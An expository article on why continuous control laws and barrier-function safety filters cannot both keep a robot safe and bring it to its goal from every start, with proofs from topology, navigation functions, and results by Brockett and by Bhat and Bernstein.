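# Topological limits on continuous safety filters for learned policies

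## What is a safety filter, and what does continuity ask of it?

A safety filter is a component between a controller and the machine it drives. It lets harmless commands through and alters, usually as little as possible, those that would take the machine into a state its designers have ruled out. Engineers have used such filters on cars with adaptive cruise control, walking robots and quadrotors, and more recently on learned controllers, whose behaviour nobody can check in advance for every situation.

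A good filter keeps the machine safe but doesn't guarantee that it can still do its job. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) filtered the output of vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. The filter's corrections pushed the robot arm into positions that the training demonstrations did not cover, and the network performed badly there. Training on more varied demonstrations helped. The filtered models then finished tasks without a collision as much as 90% of the time, compared with 0% for unfiltered models with ordinary training.

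That failure came from the data, and better data reduced it, but another kind of failure remains even with perfect data. For many systems, no controller whose action varies continuously with the state can both stay safe and reach its goal from every safe starting point. The reasons depend little on masses, friction or the quality of the training. They come from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies the properties of shapes that bending and stretching don't change.

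### One robot, one pillar

Take a robot small enough to count as a point on a flat floor. A round pillar, together with a thin margin around it, fills the disk of radius 1 centred on the point (0, 0). The goal is at (3, 0), which is behind the pillar for a robot coming from the left. The robot can move in any direction at any speed, and its controller sets the velocity directly. Its designer makes three demands:

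- The robot never touches the pillar.
- It reaches the goal from every safe start.
- Its action varies continuously with its position.

A robot can easily satisfy any two of the three requirements of safety, continuity and reaching the goal, but it turns out that it can't satisfy all three. A robot that stands still everywhere is safe and its action is continuous, but it never reaches the goal. A robot that always heads straight for the goal follows a continuous rule and gets there, but its path sometimes runs through the pillar. A robot that passes the pillar on whichever side is nearer, choosing the left in a tie, is safe and always arrives, but its action is discontinuous, because two robots a millimetre apart on either side of the line through the pillar and the goal turn in opposite directions.

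The state of a system is the information that, together with the actions, determines its future motion. This robot's state is just its position, but a car's would also include speed and heading. A feedback law, called a policy in machine learning, is a rule u = k(x) that gives the action u as a function of the current state x. The system and its feedback law together form the closed loop, which runs without outside input. We can picture the closed loop as a floor with an arrow at every point, showing the velocity of a robot standing there. These arrows form a vector field. Continuity means that arrows at neighbouring points are nearly the same.

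A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. To avoid the pillar, the robot needs the safe set, which is the floor outside the disk, to be forward invariant. The goal must be asymptotically stable, which means that trajectories starting close enough to it stay close and also converge to it. The robot then gets as near to the goal as anyone likes and stays there, though it may not reach it in finite time. Staying close and converging are independent properties. On a circular track with a single rest point and clockwise motion everywhere else, every trajectory converges to the rest point, but one that starts just past it has to go all the way round first. *Topological Obstructions to Stability and Stabilization* (Jongeneel and Moulay, 2023) uses this track as an example of convergence without stability. The goal's basin of attraction is the set of all starting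 states from which trajectories converge to the goal, and the designer wants this basin to contain the whole safe set.

### The barrier condition and the smallest correction

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Barrier Functions* that control theorists long gave more attention to convergence than to safety. They borrow Leslie Lamport's 1977 distinction for computer programs between safety, which means that bad things do not happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually do. In this sense, forward invariance is a safety property and asymptotic stability is a liveness property.

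Describe the safe set by a function h that is zero on its edge, positive inside it and negative outside. For the robot, h(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1 will do. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo proved that a set of this kind is forward invariant exactly when h never decreases along the motion at the edge (given that the slope of h does not vanish there). This is correct but awkward for design, since it places no restriction on a robot that charges at the pillar until the last instant. Requiring that h never decrease anywhere goes too far the other way, because the robot could then never come closer to the pillar than it already is. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, settled on a condition in between:

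dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. h may fall quickly when the robot is far from the pillar, but only slowly when it is near, and it may not fall at all at the edge. With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, a positive h can shrink no faster than e⁻ᵗ, so it never reaches zero. If a gust pushes the robot over the edge, h is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so h must increase, which moves the robot back toward the safe region.

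Suppose the system has the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the drift, the motion without any action, and g translates actions into motion. The robot has no drift, and its velocity equals its action. By the chain rule, dh/dt = ∇h·f + ∇h·g u, where ∇h is the gradient, the direction in which h rises fastest. The action enters linearly, so wherever it affects h, the permitted actions are those on one side of a straight line in the plane of actions, or of a flat surface if there are more than two controls. The function h is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one permitted action, and a strict one if every safe state has an action that satisfies the condition as a strict inequality.

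The filter takes the action k(x) of the nominal controller, the one that knows about the task and not about the pillar, and replaces it by the nearest permitted action. This is a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, and with one constraint it has an explicit solution. If the nominal action is already permitted, keep it. Otherwise drop a perpendicular onto the boundary line. Write a(x) = ∇h·(f + g k) + α(h) for the slack that the nominal action leaves in the condition, and b(x) = gᵀ∇h for the direction in action space that raises h fastest. Then

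u(x) = k(x) + max(0, −a(x)) · b(x) / ‖b(x)‖²

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the correction in this form, with an optional weighting that penalizes changes to some controls more than changes to others.

Suppose the nominal controller heads straight for the goal with velocity (3, 0) − x, α(h) = h, and the robot is at (−2, 1). The nominal velocity is then (5, −1), which would take the robot through the pillar. Here h = 4 and b = (−4, 2), so the slack is −22 + 4 = −18, and the filter adds (18/20)·(−4, 2) = (−3.6, 1.8). The resulting velocity is (1.4, 0.8), so the robot moves more slowly and goes around the pillar from above. At the mirror-image position (−2, −1), its velocity is (1.4, −0.8), and it goes around below. At (−2, 0), its velocity is (0.75, 0), straight toward the pillar, and along that line the velocity falls to zero at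 the pillar's edge, (−1, 0). A filter can in this way create undesired equilibria, which are rest points other than the goal.

A robot in a room with walls and several pillars must satisfy several constraints at once. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) shows that such constraints divide the state space into regions according to which of them are binding, with an explicit formula for the filter in each region. The formulas join continuously as long as the binding constraints are linearly independent. One intended use is reinforcement learning, where thousands of simulated robots train in parallel and solving an optimisation problem for each robot at every step takes too much computation.

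Some filters switch between policies. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a learned critic checks each proposed action against a constraint stated in ordinary English. If the action fails, a second policy trained only for safety takes over. This switch can make the action jump, so theorems about continuous feedback laws do not automatically apply.

### Where the continuity comes from

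Designers rarely have to choose to make a neural network continuous, because ordinary networks already are. An ordinary network repeatedly multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple function such as max(0, z) or tanh to each entry. Each step is continuous, so the whole network is too. Training changes the numbers in the matrices, but the network remains continuous. Jongeneel and Moulay also note that common architectures give maps that are at least continuous.

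Most of the exceptions occur at the output. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) lists some robot policies that produce action tokens, which come from a finite set, and others that use diffusion decoding, which refines random noise step by step into an action. If a policy picks the highest-scoring token, its action jumps wherever two tokens tie for the highest score. With diffusion, the action is a function of both the state and the noise.

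If the nominal controller is continuous and h is a strict barrier function, the composite of controller and filter is also continuous. Continuity could fail only where b(x) is zero, because the formula above divides by ‖b(x)‖². At such a state the action has no immediate effect on h, so the condition must hold with strict inequality whatever the action, which means that a(x) is positive. By continuity, a stays positive in a neighbourhood of that state, and the correction there is zero. Everywhere else the formula combines continuous functions without dividing by zero. If its ingredients are locally Lipschitz (near any state, the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state), then so is the composite, and each starting state has exactly one trajectory.

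Without strictness, continuity can fail even in very simple systems. Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023), in *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers*, consider an object on a line whose controller sets its acceleration, with the unit disk in the plane of position and velocity as the safe set. At position 1 and velocity 0, both a and b are zero. If the nominal action is zero and α(h) = h, there are states arbitrarily close to this one where the filter does nothing and others where it brakes with a strength near 1, so the action jumps. In a variant where the controls weaken with the square of the velocity, the braking command grows without limit. Choosing a different h does not help, because the points of discontinuity depend only on the safe set.

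*Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) shows that, if actions are unlimited, a strict barrier function always allows a smooth safe feedback law, while a non-strict one may allow no continuous law at all. With a strict barrier function, each state has some action that works with room to spare, so the same action also works at all nearby states. The construction covers the safe set with such patches and blends the actions smoothly where patches overlap. The blended action is safe because any average of permitted actions is permitted, but it may not be useful. The average of "go up around the pillar" and "go down around the pillar" is "stand still", which is safe but makes no progress.

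### Three tools from topology

The proofs depend on the shapes of sets and on which continuous vector fields can exist on them. In the examples, the robot moves in a round room, so the floor is finite. The safe set is a disk if the room has no pillars, a ring if it has one, and a disk with two holes if it has two.

A space is contractible if it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. A disk is contractible because all its points can slide straight to the centre, each at a steady speed proportional to its starting distance. A ring, such as the floor around a pillar, is not contractible, because a loop of string around the pillar can move and stretch but can't be pulled tight to a point without being lifted over the pillar.

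The Euler characteristic assigns a whole number to a shape. When the shape is divided into tiles, this number equals the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of tiles. It is the same for every tiling and does not change when the shape is continuously deformed. A rectangle can be deformed into a disk, so a rectangular floor can be used for all three rooms. The floor is a five-by-three grid of square tiles, with one tile removed from the middle row for each pillar. The edges around each removed tile stay in place, and the holes do not touch each other or the walls.

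| Floor | Corners | Edges | Tiles | Euler characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole (disk) | 24 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| One tile out (ring) | 24 | 38 | 14 | 0 |
| Two tiles out (disk with two holes) | 24 | 38 | 13 | −1 |

Each further pillar lowers the Euler characteristic by one. A single point has characteristic 1, and so does any bounded region that shrinks to a point. The ring has characteristic 0, so it does not shrink to a point. However, a region with characteristic 1 does not always shrink to a point, since a disk and a separate ring together also have characteristic 1.

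The last tool is the index of a rest point, a place where the arrow has length zero. The index is the number of full counter-clockwise turns the arrow makes as you walk once counter-clockwise around the point, on a circle small enough to contain no other rest point. Clockwise turns count as negative. If all arrows point inward, then on a walk that starts east of the point, the arrow faces west, then south, then east, then north. This is one counter-clockwise turn, so the index is +1. At a saddle, where motion comes in from north and south and leaves to east and west, the arrow on the same walk faces east, then south, then west, then north. This is one clockwise turn, so the index is −1.

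Every asymptotically stable point in the plane has index +1, even if trajectories spiral into it. One can continuously deform the arrows near such a point, without any of them vanishing, until they all point straight at it. The index stays the same throughout because it is a whole number and cannot change gradually. A point from which all arrows lead away also has index +1, so an index of +1 does not imply stability. In n dimensions, the same deformation argument shows that an asymptotically stable point has index (−1)ⁿ.

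The Poincaré–Hopf theorem applies to a continuous field of arrows with finitely many rest points, either on a closed surface such as a sphere or on a bounded region of the plane where the arrows point inward all along the edge. In both cases, the indices of the rest points add up to the Euler characteristic. An example on a tiled sphere makes this plausible. In this field, motion starts at every corner, runs along the edges to their midpoints, and turns from there into the middles of the tiles. The corners are sources with index +1, the midpoints of the edges are saddles with index −1, and the middles of the tiles are stable points with index +1. The indices therefore add up to the number of corners minus edges plus tiles, which is the Euler characteristic.

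Jongeneel and Moulay apply the theorem to a model of a tumour and the immune system. Its states fill a rectangle, which has characteristic 1, and the arrows at the edge point inward. The two stable states, one benign and one malignant, contribute +2, and a saddle between them contributes the −1 needed to bring the total to 1. A treatment that changes the dynamics continuously, and keeps the arrows at the edge pointing inward, cannot remove the malignant state alone; the saddle has to merge with it and vanish too. De Sa and Ames use a related consequence for safe sets of any dimension. If a bounded safe set has a characteristic other than zero, and the arrows of a continuous closed loop never point out of it at the edge, the loop has a rest point somewhere inside.

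### Safety, convergence, or both

Designers of safety filters know that safety and performance can conflict, and they usually decide in advance which takes priority. Ames and colleagues, in the 2016 paper, made safety a hard constraint and convergence a soft one that the optimisation may relax. Their example is a car on cruise control set to a higher speed than that of the car in front. The conflict there is physical, because no action would satisfy both requirements. In the pillar example, by contrast, every safe start has a safe path to the goal, and the conflict arises only when a single continuous rule must work for all the starts.

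It therefore matters whether a theorem concerns convergence, safety, or both. Convergence alone can be impossible even without obstacles. In 1983 Roger Brockett showed that a continuous feedback law can make a rest point asymptotically stable only if the system can produce every sufficiently small velocity, in every direction, at some state and with some action. Many systems that can be steered to any position fail this test, including wheeled vehicles. Safety alone also has limits, and de Sa and Ames derive a counterpart of Brockett's condition for safe sets whose Euler characteristic is not zero. The point robot can achieve either convergence or safety alone, since it can take any velocity at any position. The difficulty arises when one continuous law must both keep it off the pillar and bring it to the goal from every starting position.

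## Why can no continuous controller guide every start around an obstacle?

A robot to the left of the pillar can pass it on either side, but no continuous control law can guide it around the pillar from every starting position. The proof follows a whole loop of starting positions at once instead of a single trajectory.

### The loop argument

Suppose a continuous feedback law keeps the robot off the pillar, makes the goal at (3, 0) asymptotically stable, and brings the robot there from every safe start. Imagine a robot starting at every point of the circle of radius 2 around the pillar's centre, all moving under this law without affecting one another.

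1. The robots always form an unbroken closed loop. Neighbours start close together and have nearly the same velocity, so at any later time they are still close together.
2. Choose a disk D around the goal, small enough not to touch the pillar. Since the goal is stable, there is a smaller disk D′ such that a robot that enters D′ never leaves D again.
3. Every robot enters D′ at some time, and at that moment its neighbours on a short arc of the loop are in D′ too. Finitely many such arcs cover the loop. After the latest of their finitely many entry times, the whole loop lies in D.
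4. Inside D, slide every robot straight to the goal. The loop shrinks to a point.
5. Now count how many times the loop winds around the pillar. This is a whole number, so it can't change while the loop moves continuously and never crosses the pillar. It was 1 at the start and is 0 at the end, which is a contradiction.

Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates the problem with a dog trying to reach a stationary cat on the other side of an obstacle. At some position, the dog's choice between going left and going right must change discontinuously.

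Step 1 uses continuity. A controller that sends each robot past the pillar on the nearer side is discontinuous at (−2, 0), so the loop breaks there. The broken loop can then slide around both sides of the pillar and gather at the goal.

Step 1 also requires each start to have only one trajectory, which continuity alone doesn't guarantee. With dx/dt = 3x^(2/3), a point at x = 0 can stay there forever or leave along x = t³. Kvalheim's *Asymptotic Stability and Differential Topology* explicitly assumes uniqueness. Locally Lipschitz closed loops satisfy this assumption, and the usual neural networks give such a loop when the robot's dynamics are smooth.

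Stability enters in steps 2 and 3, and it is easy to underestimate how much depends on it. Let r be the robot's distance from the pillar's centre and θ its angle around the pillar, with the goal at r = 3 and θ = 0, and consider the law

dr/dt = 3 − r, dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ

This law is continuous, and it is safe because the robot moves outward at the pillar's edge. Every trajectory also converges to the goal. But robots circle the pillar in only one direction, as on the circular track of the first section, so a robot just past the goal makes a full lap before it returns. However long we wait, some robots from the original loop are still on their way round, and the loop still encircles the pillar. A designer who requires only convergence can therefore have it, but the smallest push in the wrong direction sends the robot on another lap.

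### Basins of attraction shrink to a point

The argument works just as well for all starts together. Write Φ(t, x) for the position at time t of a robot that started at x, and squeeze infinite time into the interval from 0 to 1:

H(s, x) = Φ(s/(1 − s), x) for s < 1, and H(1, x) = the goal

As s runs from 0 to 1, H moves every point of the basin along its own trajectory to the goal. H is continuous for s < 1 because Φ is, and at s = 1 because of stability, by the reasoning of steps 2 and 3. So the basin of an asymptotically stable rest point is contractible. Jongeneel and Moulay call this Sontag's condition. Sontag mentions John Milnor's stronger theorem that a smooth change of coordinates turns the basin into all of Euclidean space.

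The basin can contain the entire safe set only if the safe set is contractible, and a floor with a free-standing pillar isn't, whatever the pillar's size. If the pillar is moved against the wall, no loop on the floor can enclose it. The floor is then a disk with a dent in its edge, which is contractible, so this obstruction disappears.

In three dimensions, the argument sometimes needs a sphere of starting positions instead of a loop. If a drone has to avoid a ball hanging in the middle of a room, any loop of starting positions around the ball can slip off over the top, so the argument uses a sphere that encloses the ball. If every start reached the goal, the flow would carry the whole sphere into a small region around the goal, where it could shrink to a point, all without crossing the ball. This is impossible for the same reason as before. Seen from the ball's centre, the sphere covers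 every direction once, counted with orientation, and this whole number cannot drop to zero while the sphere moves continuously without crossing the ball. In n dimensions, the same argument uses a sphere of dimension n − 1.

In the same room, a floor-to-ceiling column rules out a continuous controller that works from every start, because a loop around the column can't be shrunk to a point, as on the flat floor. An arch standing on the floor also rules one out, because a loop threaded through it can't be pulled off. A crate on the floor doesn't if the drone has room to fly over it, because the remaining space is a solid ball with a dent in it.

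### Counting the rest points

Contractibility shows that some start fails. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem shows that the failing starts include rest points other than the goal. A round room with M round pillars has Euler characteristic 1 − M. If the closed-loop vector field points into the free floor along the walls and pillars, the indices of all its rest points add up to this number. The goal contributes +1, so the indices of the other rest points must sum to −M.

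An ordinary rest point, meaning one near which speed grows in proportion to distance in every direction, has index +1 or −1. With M pillars, there are then at least M saddles among the undesired equilibria. Each additional stable point, where the robot would get trapped, adds +1 and requires another saddle to balance it. *Avoidance of Concave Obstacles through Rotation of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2023) treats one stationary point per obstacle as unavoidable for a smooth vector field and requires only that none of these points be a trap. Two saddles can merge into a single rest point of index −2, but a slight change in the controller separates them again.

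The count is the same for M balls in a three-dimensional room, although the intermediate signs differ. The room's Euler characteristic is 1 + M, so the indices of an inward-pointing field sum to −(1 + M). A stable goal has index −1, so the indices of the other equilibria again sum to −M.

The count uses only the arrows, so unlike the loop argument, it doesn't require unique trajectories. Jongeneel and Moulay show that a stable point has the same index even without uniqueness, because the arrows near it deform into the steepest-descent arrows of a Lyapunov function, a kind of height that falls along every trajectory. The extra rest points therefore exist even if some starts have several possible trajectories, and one possible trajectory from each rest point is to stay there forever.

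*Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) locates these points exactly for its own controller in a room with M balls. Each ball has one undesired equilibrium, at the point on its surface farthest from the goal. For the pillar of radius 1 at (0, 0) and the goal at (3, 0), that point is (−1, 0), where the filtered robot of the first section came to rest.

### Navigation functions

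If at least one saddle per pillar is unavoidable, the best possible controller has exactly one per pillar and no traps. Daniel Koditschek and Elon Rimon showed how to construct such a controller.

In 1978 Oussama Khatib and J.-F. Le Maitre proposed steering robots with an artificial potential, an imaginary landscape that is low at the goal and rises steeply near obstacles, so that a robot moving downhill avoids them. To handle several obstacles, they added up the individual potentials. The method became popular, but *Autonomous Mobile Robots Controlled by Navigation Functions* (Koditschek, 1989) recounts that researchers who added more obstacles kept finding spurious minima, hollows where the robot stalled far from the goal. The potentials were also infinitely high at the obstacles, which would require infinite force that no motor can deliver.

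Saddles are necessary, but topology doesn't require these hollows. Koditschek (1987), in *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions*, argued that for a bounded planar region with arbitrary fixed obstacles there should be potentials with a single minimum, and constructed some for disks with smaller disks removed. Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, then defined a navigation function as a function φ on the free space with four properties:

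- It is smooth (in fact analytic, which means that a power series represents it near every point).
- Its only minimum is at the goal.
- Its critical points, where the slope is zero, are all non-degenerate, so none of them is a flat patch or a merged saddle.
- It equals 1 everywhere on the walls and obstacles and is less than 1 elsewhere.

The robot moves with velocity −∇φ, so φ decreases along every trajectory. The robot can't hit anything, because φ is highest on the boundary of the free space. It therefore converges to a critical point of φ, and only the minimum attracts every starting point in a neighbourhood around it.

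One saddle per pillar is the fewest possible when φ has a single minimum. In the plane, minima and maxima of φ are rest points of index +1 and saddles have index −1, so the number of minima plus maxima minus saddles equals 1 − M. With one minimum, the number of saddles is therefore M plus the number of maxima, which is at least M.

For round obstacles in a round room, Rimon and Koditschek gave an explicit formula. Let d be the distance to the goal. For each pillar, take the squared distance from its centre minus its squared radius, and for the room take its squared radius minus the squared distance from its centre. The product β of all these terms is zero exactly on the walls and pillars. Then

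φ = d² / (d²ᵏ + β)^(1/k)

Multiplying the obstacle terms instead of adding potentials helps to avoid the hollows, provided the whole number k is large enough. A large k pushes the unwanted critical points toward the obstacles. Close to an obstacle, the landscape falls away in a direction parallel to the obstacle's surface, so a critical point there can't be a minimum. The theorem guarantees that every such room has a threshold for k.

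In the running example, let the room have radius 5 and the pillar radius 1, both centred on (0, 0), with the goal at (3, 0). Then β = (25 − r²)(r² − 1), and φ has exactly one critical point besides the goal. It lies behind the pillar, at about (−1.95, 0) for k = 3 and (−1.23, 0) for k = 10, and is a saddle that attracts along the x-axis and repels sideways. Only the starts on the segment from the pillar's edge at (−1, 0) to the wall at (−5, 0) fail to reach the goal. Removing this segment from the ring-shaped floor leaves a contractible set, as the goal's basin must be.

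Convergence is almost global because the segment has no area, so a robot placed at random on the floor lands on it with probability zero. Rimon and Koditschek (1990), in *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, state that no smooth controller that depends only on the current state can do better. A robot that starts very close to the segment first drifts toward the saddle, then moves away sideways at a speed proportional to its distance from the line. Each tenfold reduction in the initial distance adds roughly the same amount of time to the delay. Most starts therefore lose little time, but the arrival time has no upper bound, and measurement noise can make this worse near the saddle.

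Real robots have mass and can't set their velocity directly. The last property in the definition lets the method work for them too, with −∇φ applied as a force and friction added. For a robot of unit mass, the total energy is φ plus half the squared speed, and it never increases. The robot would need an energy of at least 1 to touch a wall. If it starts at rest anywhere in the interior, it has less than that, so it never reaches the wall, and its motors need only a bounded force.

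None of this depends on the obstacles being round. Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, proved that a navigation function remains a navigation function under any analytic change of coordinates, so a formula for round pillars also yields one for every room that deforms into a room with round pillars. They also used Stephen Smale's results to show that smooth navigation functions exist on every bounded, connected free space with a smooth boundary. In his 1989 review, Koditschek called this existence result surprising, but he called convergence from every start "hopeless" for a smooth controller without memory or time dependence in all but uninterestingly simple cases.

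These functions exist, but they aren't necessarily easy to compute. The constructions assume a perfect map. In complicated problems with many dimensions, the obstacles and the connections between free regions are known only implicitly, which makes the method hard to apply correctly (LaValle 2020, *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek*).

### Rotation obstructs without any obstacle

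So far, the hole in the safe set has come from an obstacle. Rotation creates a hole even without one, because a body that keeps turning returns to its starting orientation.

Suppose a point moves on a circle at angle θ, and the controller sets its angular velocity f(θ). If the goal θ = 0 is stable, there are points just counter-clockwise of it where f is negative and points just clockwise of it where f is positive. Since f is continuous, it must be zero somewhere on the long way around the circle between a point of each kind, and a point that starts there stays there. With f(θ) = −sin θ, this happens at θ = π, opposite the goal, and every other start converges to the goal. *On topological properties of closed attractors* (2025) describes the remedy for a pendulum as cutting the circle with a single jump in the feedback.

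Bhat and Bernstein (2000), in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion*, proved the general theorem. Describe a mechanical system by its configuration, meaning the positions and angles of its parts, together with its velocities. If the possible configurations form a closed, bounded space without an edge, such as a circle, a sphere or the set of all orientations of a rigid body, then no continuous feedback law makes any rest state globally asymptotically stable. (They assume unique trajectories, as in the loop argument.)

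Their proof applies the loop argument to the space of all configurations instead of a loop. If the system started at rest in any configuration and always converged to the same stable rest state, then its motion, ignoring velocities, would shrink the space of configurations to a point within itself. But no closed, bounded space without an edge is contractible, except a single point.

The theorem still applies if the system can also slide or roll without limit, as long as some part of it rotates. It covers pendulums, tops, gyroscopes and spacecraft. Bhat and Bernstein loosely summarize it as covering every mechanical system with at least one rotational degree of freedom. Giving the controller an internal state that evolves continuously doesn't help, because this adds dimensions to the state space but the circle or sphere inside it still can't be shrunk to a point.

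An obstacle can sometimes make it possible for a continuous controller to reach the goal from every permitted start. The directions in which a telescope can point form a sphere, so no continuous law can bring it to a given direction from all the others. If a patch of sky around the sun is forbidden, the remaining directions form a disk, and *Constrained Stabilization on the n-Sphere* (2019) shows that continuous feedback can then steer the telescope to the goal from every permitted direction. If a second patch, around the moon, is also forbidden, the remaining directions form a ring, and continuous feedback can again achieve only almost global convergence at best.

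Counting rest points can miss the obstruction. Jongeneel and Moulay consider the space of planes through a point in three dimensions, which has the same shape as the space of orientations of a rod with identical ends. Its Euler characteristic is 1, so a continuous vector field on it can have a single rest point, and that point can be stable. But because the space is not contractible, some trajectories must fail to reach it. In their example, these trajectories follow a closed orbit.

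### Unwinding

Many controllers had seemed to get around this limit, and some papers claimed global stability for spacecraft attitude. Bhat and Bernstein traced the contradiction to the coordinates used to describe attitude.

Suppose a motor applies the torque u = −kθ − cω to a wheel on a fixed axle, where θ is the wheel's angle, ω is its angular velocity, and k and c are positive. If θ is treated as a real number, the system is a damped spring, and θ converges to 0 from every starting state. But θ = 0 and θ = 4π are the same position of the wheel. If the wheel starts at rest with θ = 4π, it is already in the target position, but the controller turns it back two full revolutions to get there again. Bhat and Bernstein call this unwinding. The torque is not a function of the wheel's physical state, because it differs for the same position and velocity depending on how many full turns are included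 in θ.

Restricting θ to the range from −π to π prevents the unwinding, but the torque then jumps when the wheel is half a turn from its target. Replacing θ with sin θ prevents the unwinding and keeps the torque continuous, but it gives the wheel a second rest position half a turn from the target.

The same fault is harder to see in spacecraft. Engineers often describe attitude by a unit quaternion, four numbers whose squares add up to 1. For a rotation by an angle α about some axis, the first number is cos(α/2), and the other three are sin(α/2) times the direction of the axis. Quaternions avoid the singularities of three-angle descriptions, but each attitude has two of them, q and −q, because rotations by α and α + 360° have the same result. The target attitude corresponds to both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0).

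Bhat and Bernstein analyse a typical controller, which brakes the spin and adds a torque that depends on the last three numbers of the quaternion. It makes (1, 0, 0, 0) stable and (−1, 0, 0, 0) unstable. Suppose a spacecraft is at rest 2° from its target, but because of earlier manoeuvres its computer represents this as a rotation by 358°. The first number is close to −1, so the controller drives the quaternion away from the unstable point to (1, 0, 0, 0), and the spacecraft turns through 358° to correct an error of 2°. This wastes fuel and can excite vibrations.

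Bhat and Bernstein disagree with authors who considered the second rest point harmless. Those authors reasoned that both quaternions represent the desired attitude, so a spacecraft that converges to either one has reached it. Bhat and Bernstein object that a spacecraft violates stability if it starts arbitrarily close to its target and then swings almost all the way around, like the robot that made an extra lap around the pillar.

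### A region without holes is not always enough

Contractibility is necessary for a continuous law to work from every start, but it isn't sufficient. *On topological obstructions to global stabilization of an inverted pendulum* (Polekhin, 2017) studies a pendulum whose controller can only move the pivot horizontally, and considers only positions above the horizontal. These positions form an arc, and together with the possible velocities they form a contractible strip. Some vector field on this strip has a single stable rest point that attracts every state, but the controller can't produce such a field. When the pendulum is horizontal, a horizontal push acts along the rod and doesn't turn it, so gravity pulls the pendulum down.

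Polekhin's proof uses a path of starting states. At one end of the path, the pendulum is already falling through the horizontal. At the other, it is just entering a small neighbourhood of the upright state, where the controller catches it. If the pendulum falls from some start, it also falls from all nearby starts, and the same is true of being caught. Because the path is connected, these two groups of starts can't cover all of it, so there is at least one start from which the pendulum neither falls nor gets near the upright state. This holds for every control law that is locally Lipschitz in the state and makes the upright state stable, even if the law also varies with time. Any loop in the region can be shrunk to a point, and the obstruction comes entirely from the directions in which the controller can push.

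## Why can some steerable systems not be brought to rest by continuous feedback?

A wheeled robot on an empty floor can reach every position and heading, but no continuous feedback law can park it at a given spot with a given heading, even if it starts a millimetre away. The cause is the limited set of directions in which the robot can move. The loop argument doesn't explain this, because it requires a hole in the set of states, and there is none around the parking spot.

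### What controllability does not guarantee

A system is controllable if, for any two states, some schedule of actions takes it from the first to the second. A fixed schedule can't correct for disturbances, so engineers usually want a feedback law. For linear systems, which have the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu with fixed matrices A and B, controllability guarantees a continuous law that makes the goal asymptotically stable. But in 1979 Sussmann found a controllable nonlinear system that no continuous law stabilizes from every start, as Coron (2001) recounts in *On the stabilization of some nonlinear control systems*. His example did not rule out a law that works near the goal. According to Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilization and Safety*, the conjecture that some reasonable form of controllability guarantees such a law was still common in 1983, when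 Brockett refuted it with a simple test.

Brockett's condition applies to a system dx/dt = f(x, u) that rests at the goal x = 0 under the action u = 0. If a continuous feedback law makes the goal asymptotically stable, then the states and actions in any neighborhood of 0, however small, must produce every sufficiently small velocity. Controllable linear systems dx/dt = Ax + Bu always satisfy this condition, because the columns of A and B together span the whole space, so Ax + Bu can equal any vector.

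In the plane, the index shows why some such condition must hold. Orsi, Praly and Mareels (2003) give the example dx/dt = u₁, dy/dt = u₁u₂. This system can take any velocity except a vertical one, and it can reach every point by zigzagging. But a stable point has index +1, so the closed-loop velocity must point straight up somewhere on a small circle around it. The system cannot move straight up, so no continuous feedback law can stabilize it.

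### The proof in four steps

Brockett's proof works in any number of dimensions. Suppose the continuous feedback law u = k(x), with k(0) = 0, makes the goal asymptotically stable, and let F(x) = f(x, k(x)) denote the closed-loop dynamics.

1. An asymptotically stable closed loop has a smooth Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere nearby, and strictly decreasing along every other trajectory. Let M be the set of states near the goal where V is at most c. A small enough c makes M as small as we like. M shrinks to the goal along the trajectories, so its Euler characteristic is 1.
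2. V decreases at the edge of M, so F points strictly inward there. The edge is closed and bounded, so V decreases at every point of it at some minimum rate m > 0.
3. Subtract a constant vector e from F. At the edge, this changes the rate at which V decreases by at most ‖e‖ times the steepest slope of V. If e is small enough, the change is less than m, and F − e still points inward.
4. By the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, a continuous field that points inward along the whole edge of M has a zero inside. At that state x*, f(x*, k(x*)) = e.

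For every sufficiently small velocity e, the system can therefore produce e at some state near the goal. The action at that state is also near 0 because k is continuous.

If a steady wind adds the velocity −e everywhere, a stable closed loop still has a rest point near the goal, provided the wind is light enough. To stand still at that point, the robot has to move with velocity e relative to the air. Since e can be any small velocity, the robot must be able to produce all of them, including those in directions it might never use in calm air.

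Brockett assumed a differentiable feedback law. In 1989 Zabczyk extended the result to continuous laws whose closed loops have unique trajectories, and Orsi and colleagues later showed that uniqueness isn't needed.

### A counter that only loops can change

Brockett's counterexample to the conjecture is the nonholonomic integrator, which has three state variables and two controls:

dx/dt = u, dy/dt = v, dz/dt = yu − xv

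We can picture a robot at the point (x, y) on a floor, with a counter z. As the robot moves, the line from the origin to the robot sweeps over the floor, and z changes by twice the swept area, with clockwise sweeps counting as positive. The robot can reach any combination of position and count by driving to the right position and then around a closed loop that encloses the right area. For instance, a clockwise square with side s raises z by 2s² and returns the robot to its starting position.

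The system cannot produce the velocity (0, 0, ε) for any nonzero ε, which would change the counter while the robot stands still. The first two entries require u = 0 and v = 0, so the third entry is y·0 − x·0 = 0. This holds at every state, so the system fails Brockett's condition, and no continuous feedback law makes the goal (0, 0, 0) asymptotically stable.

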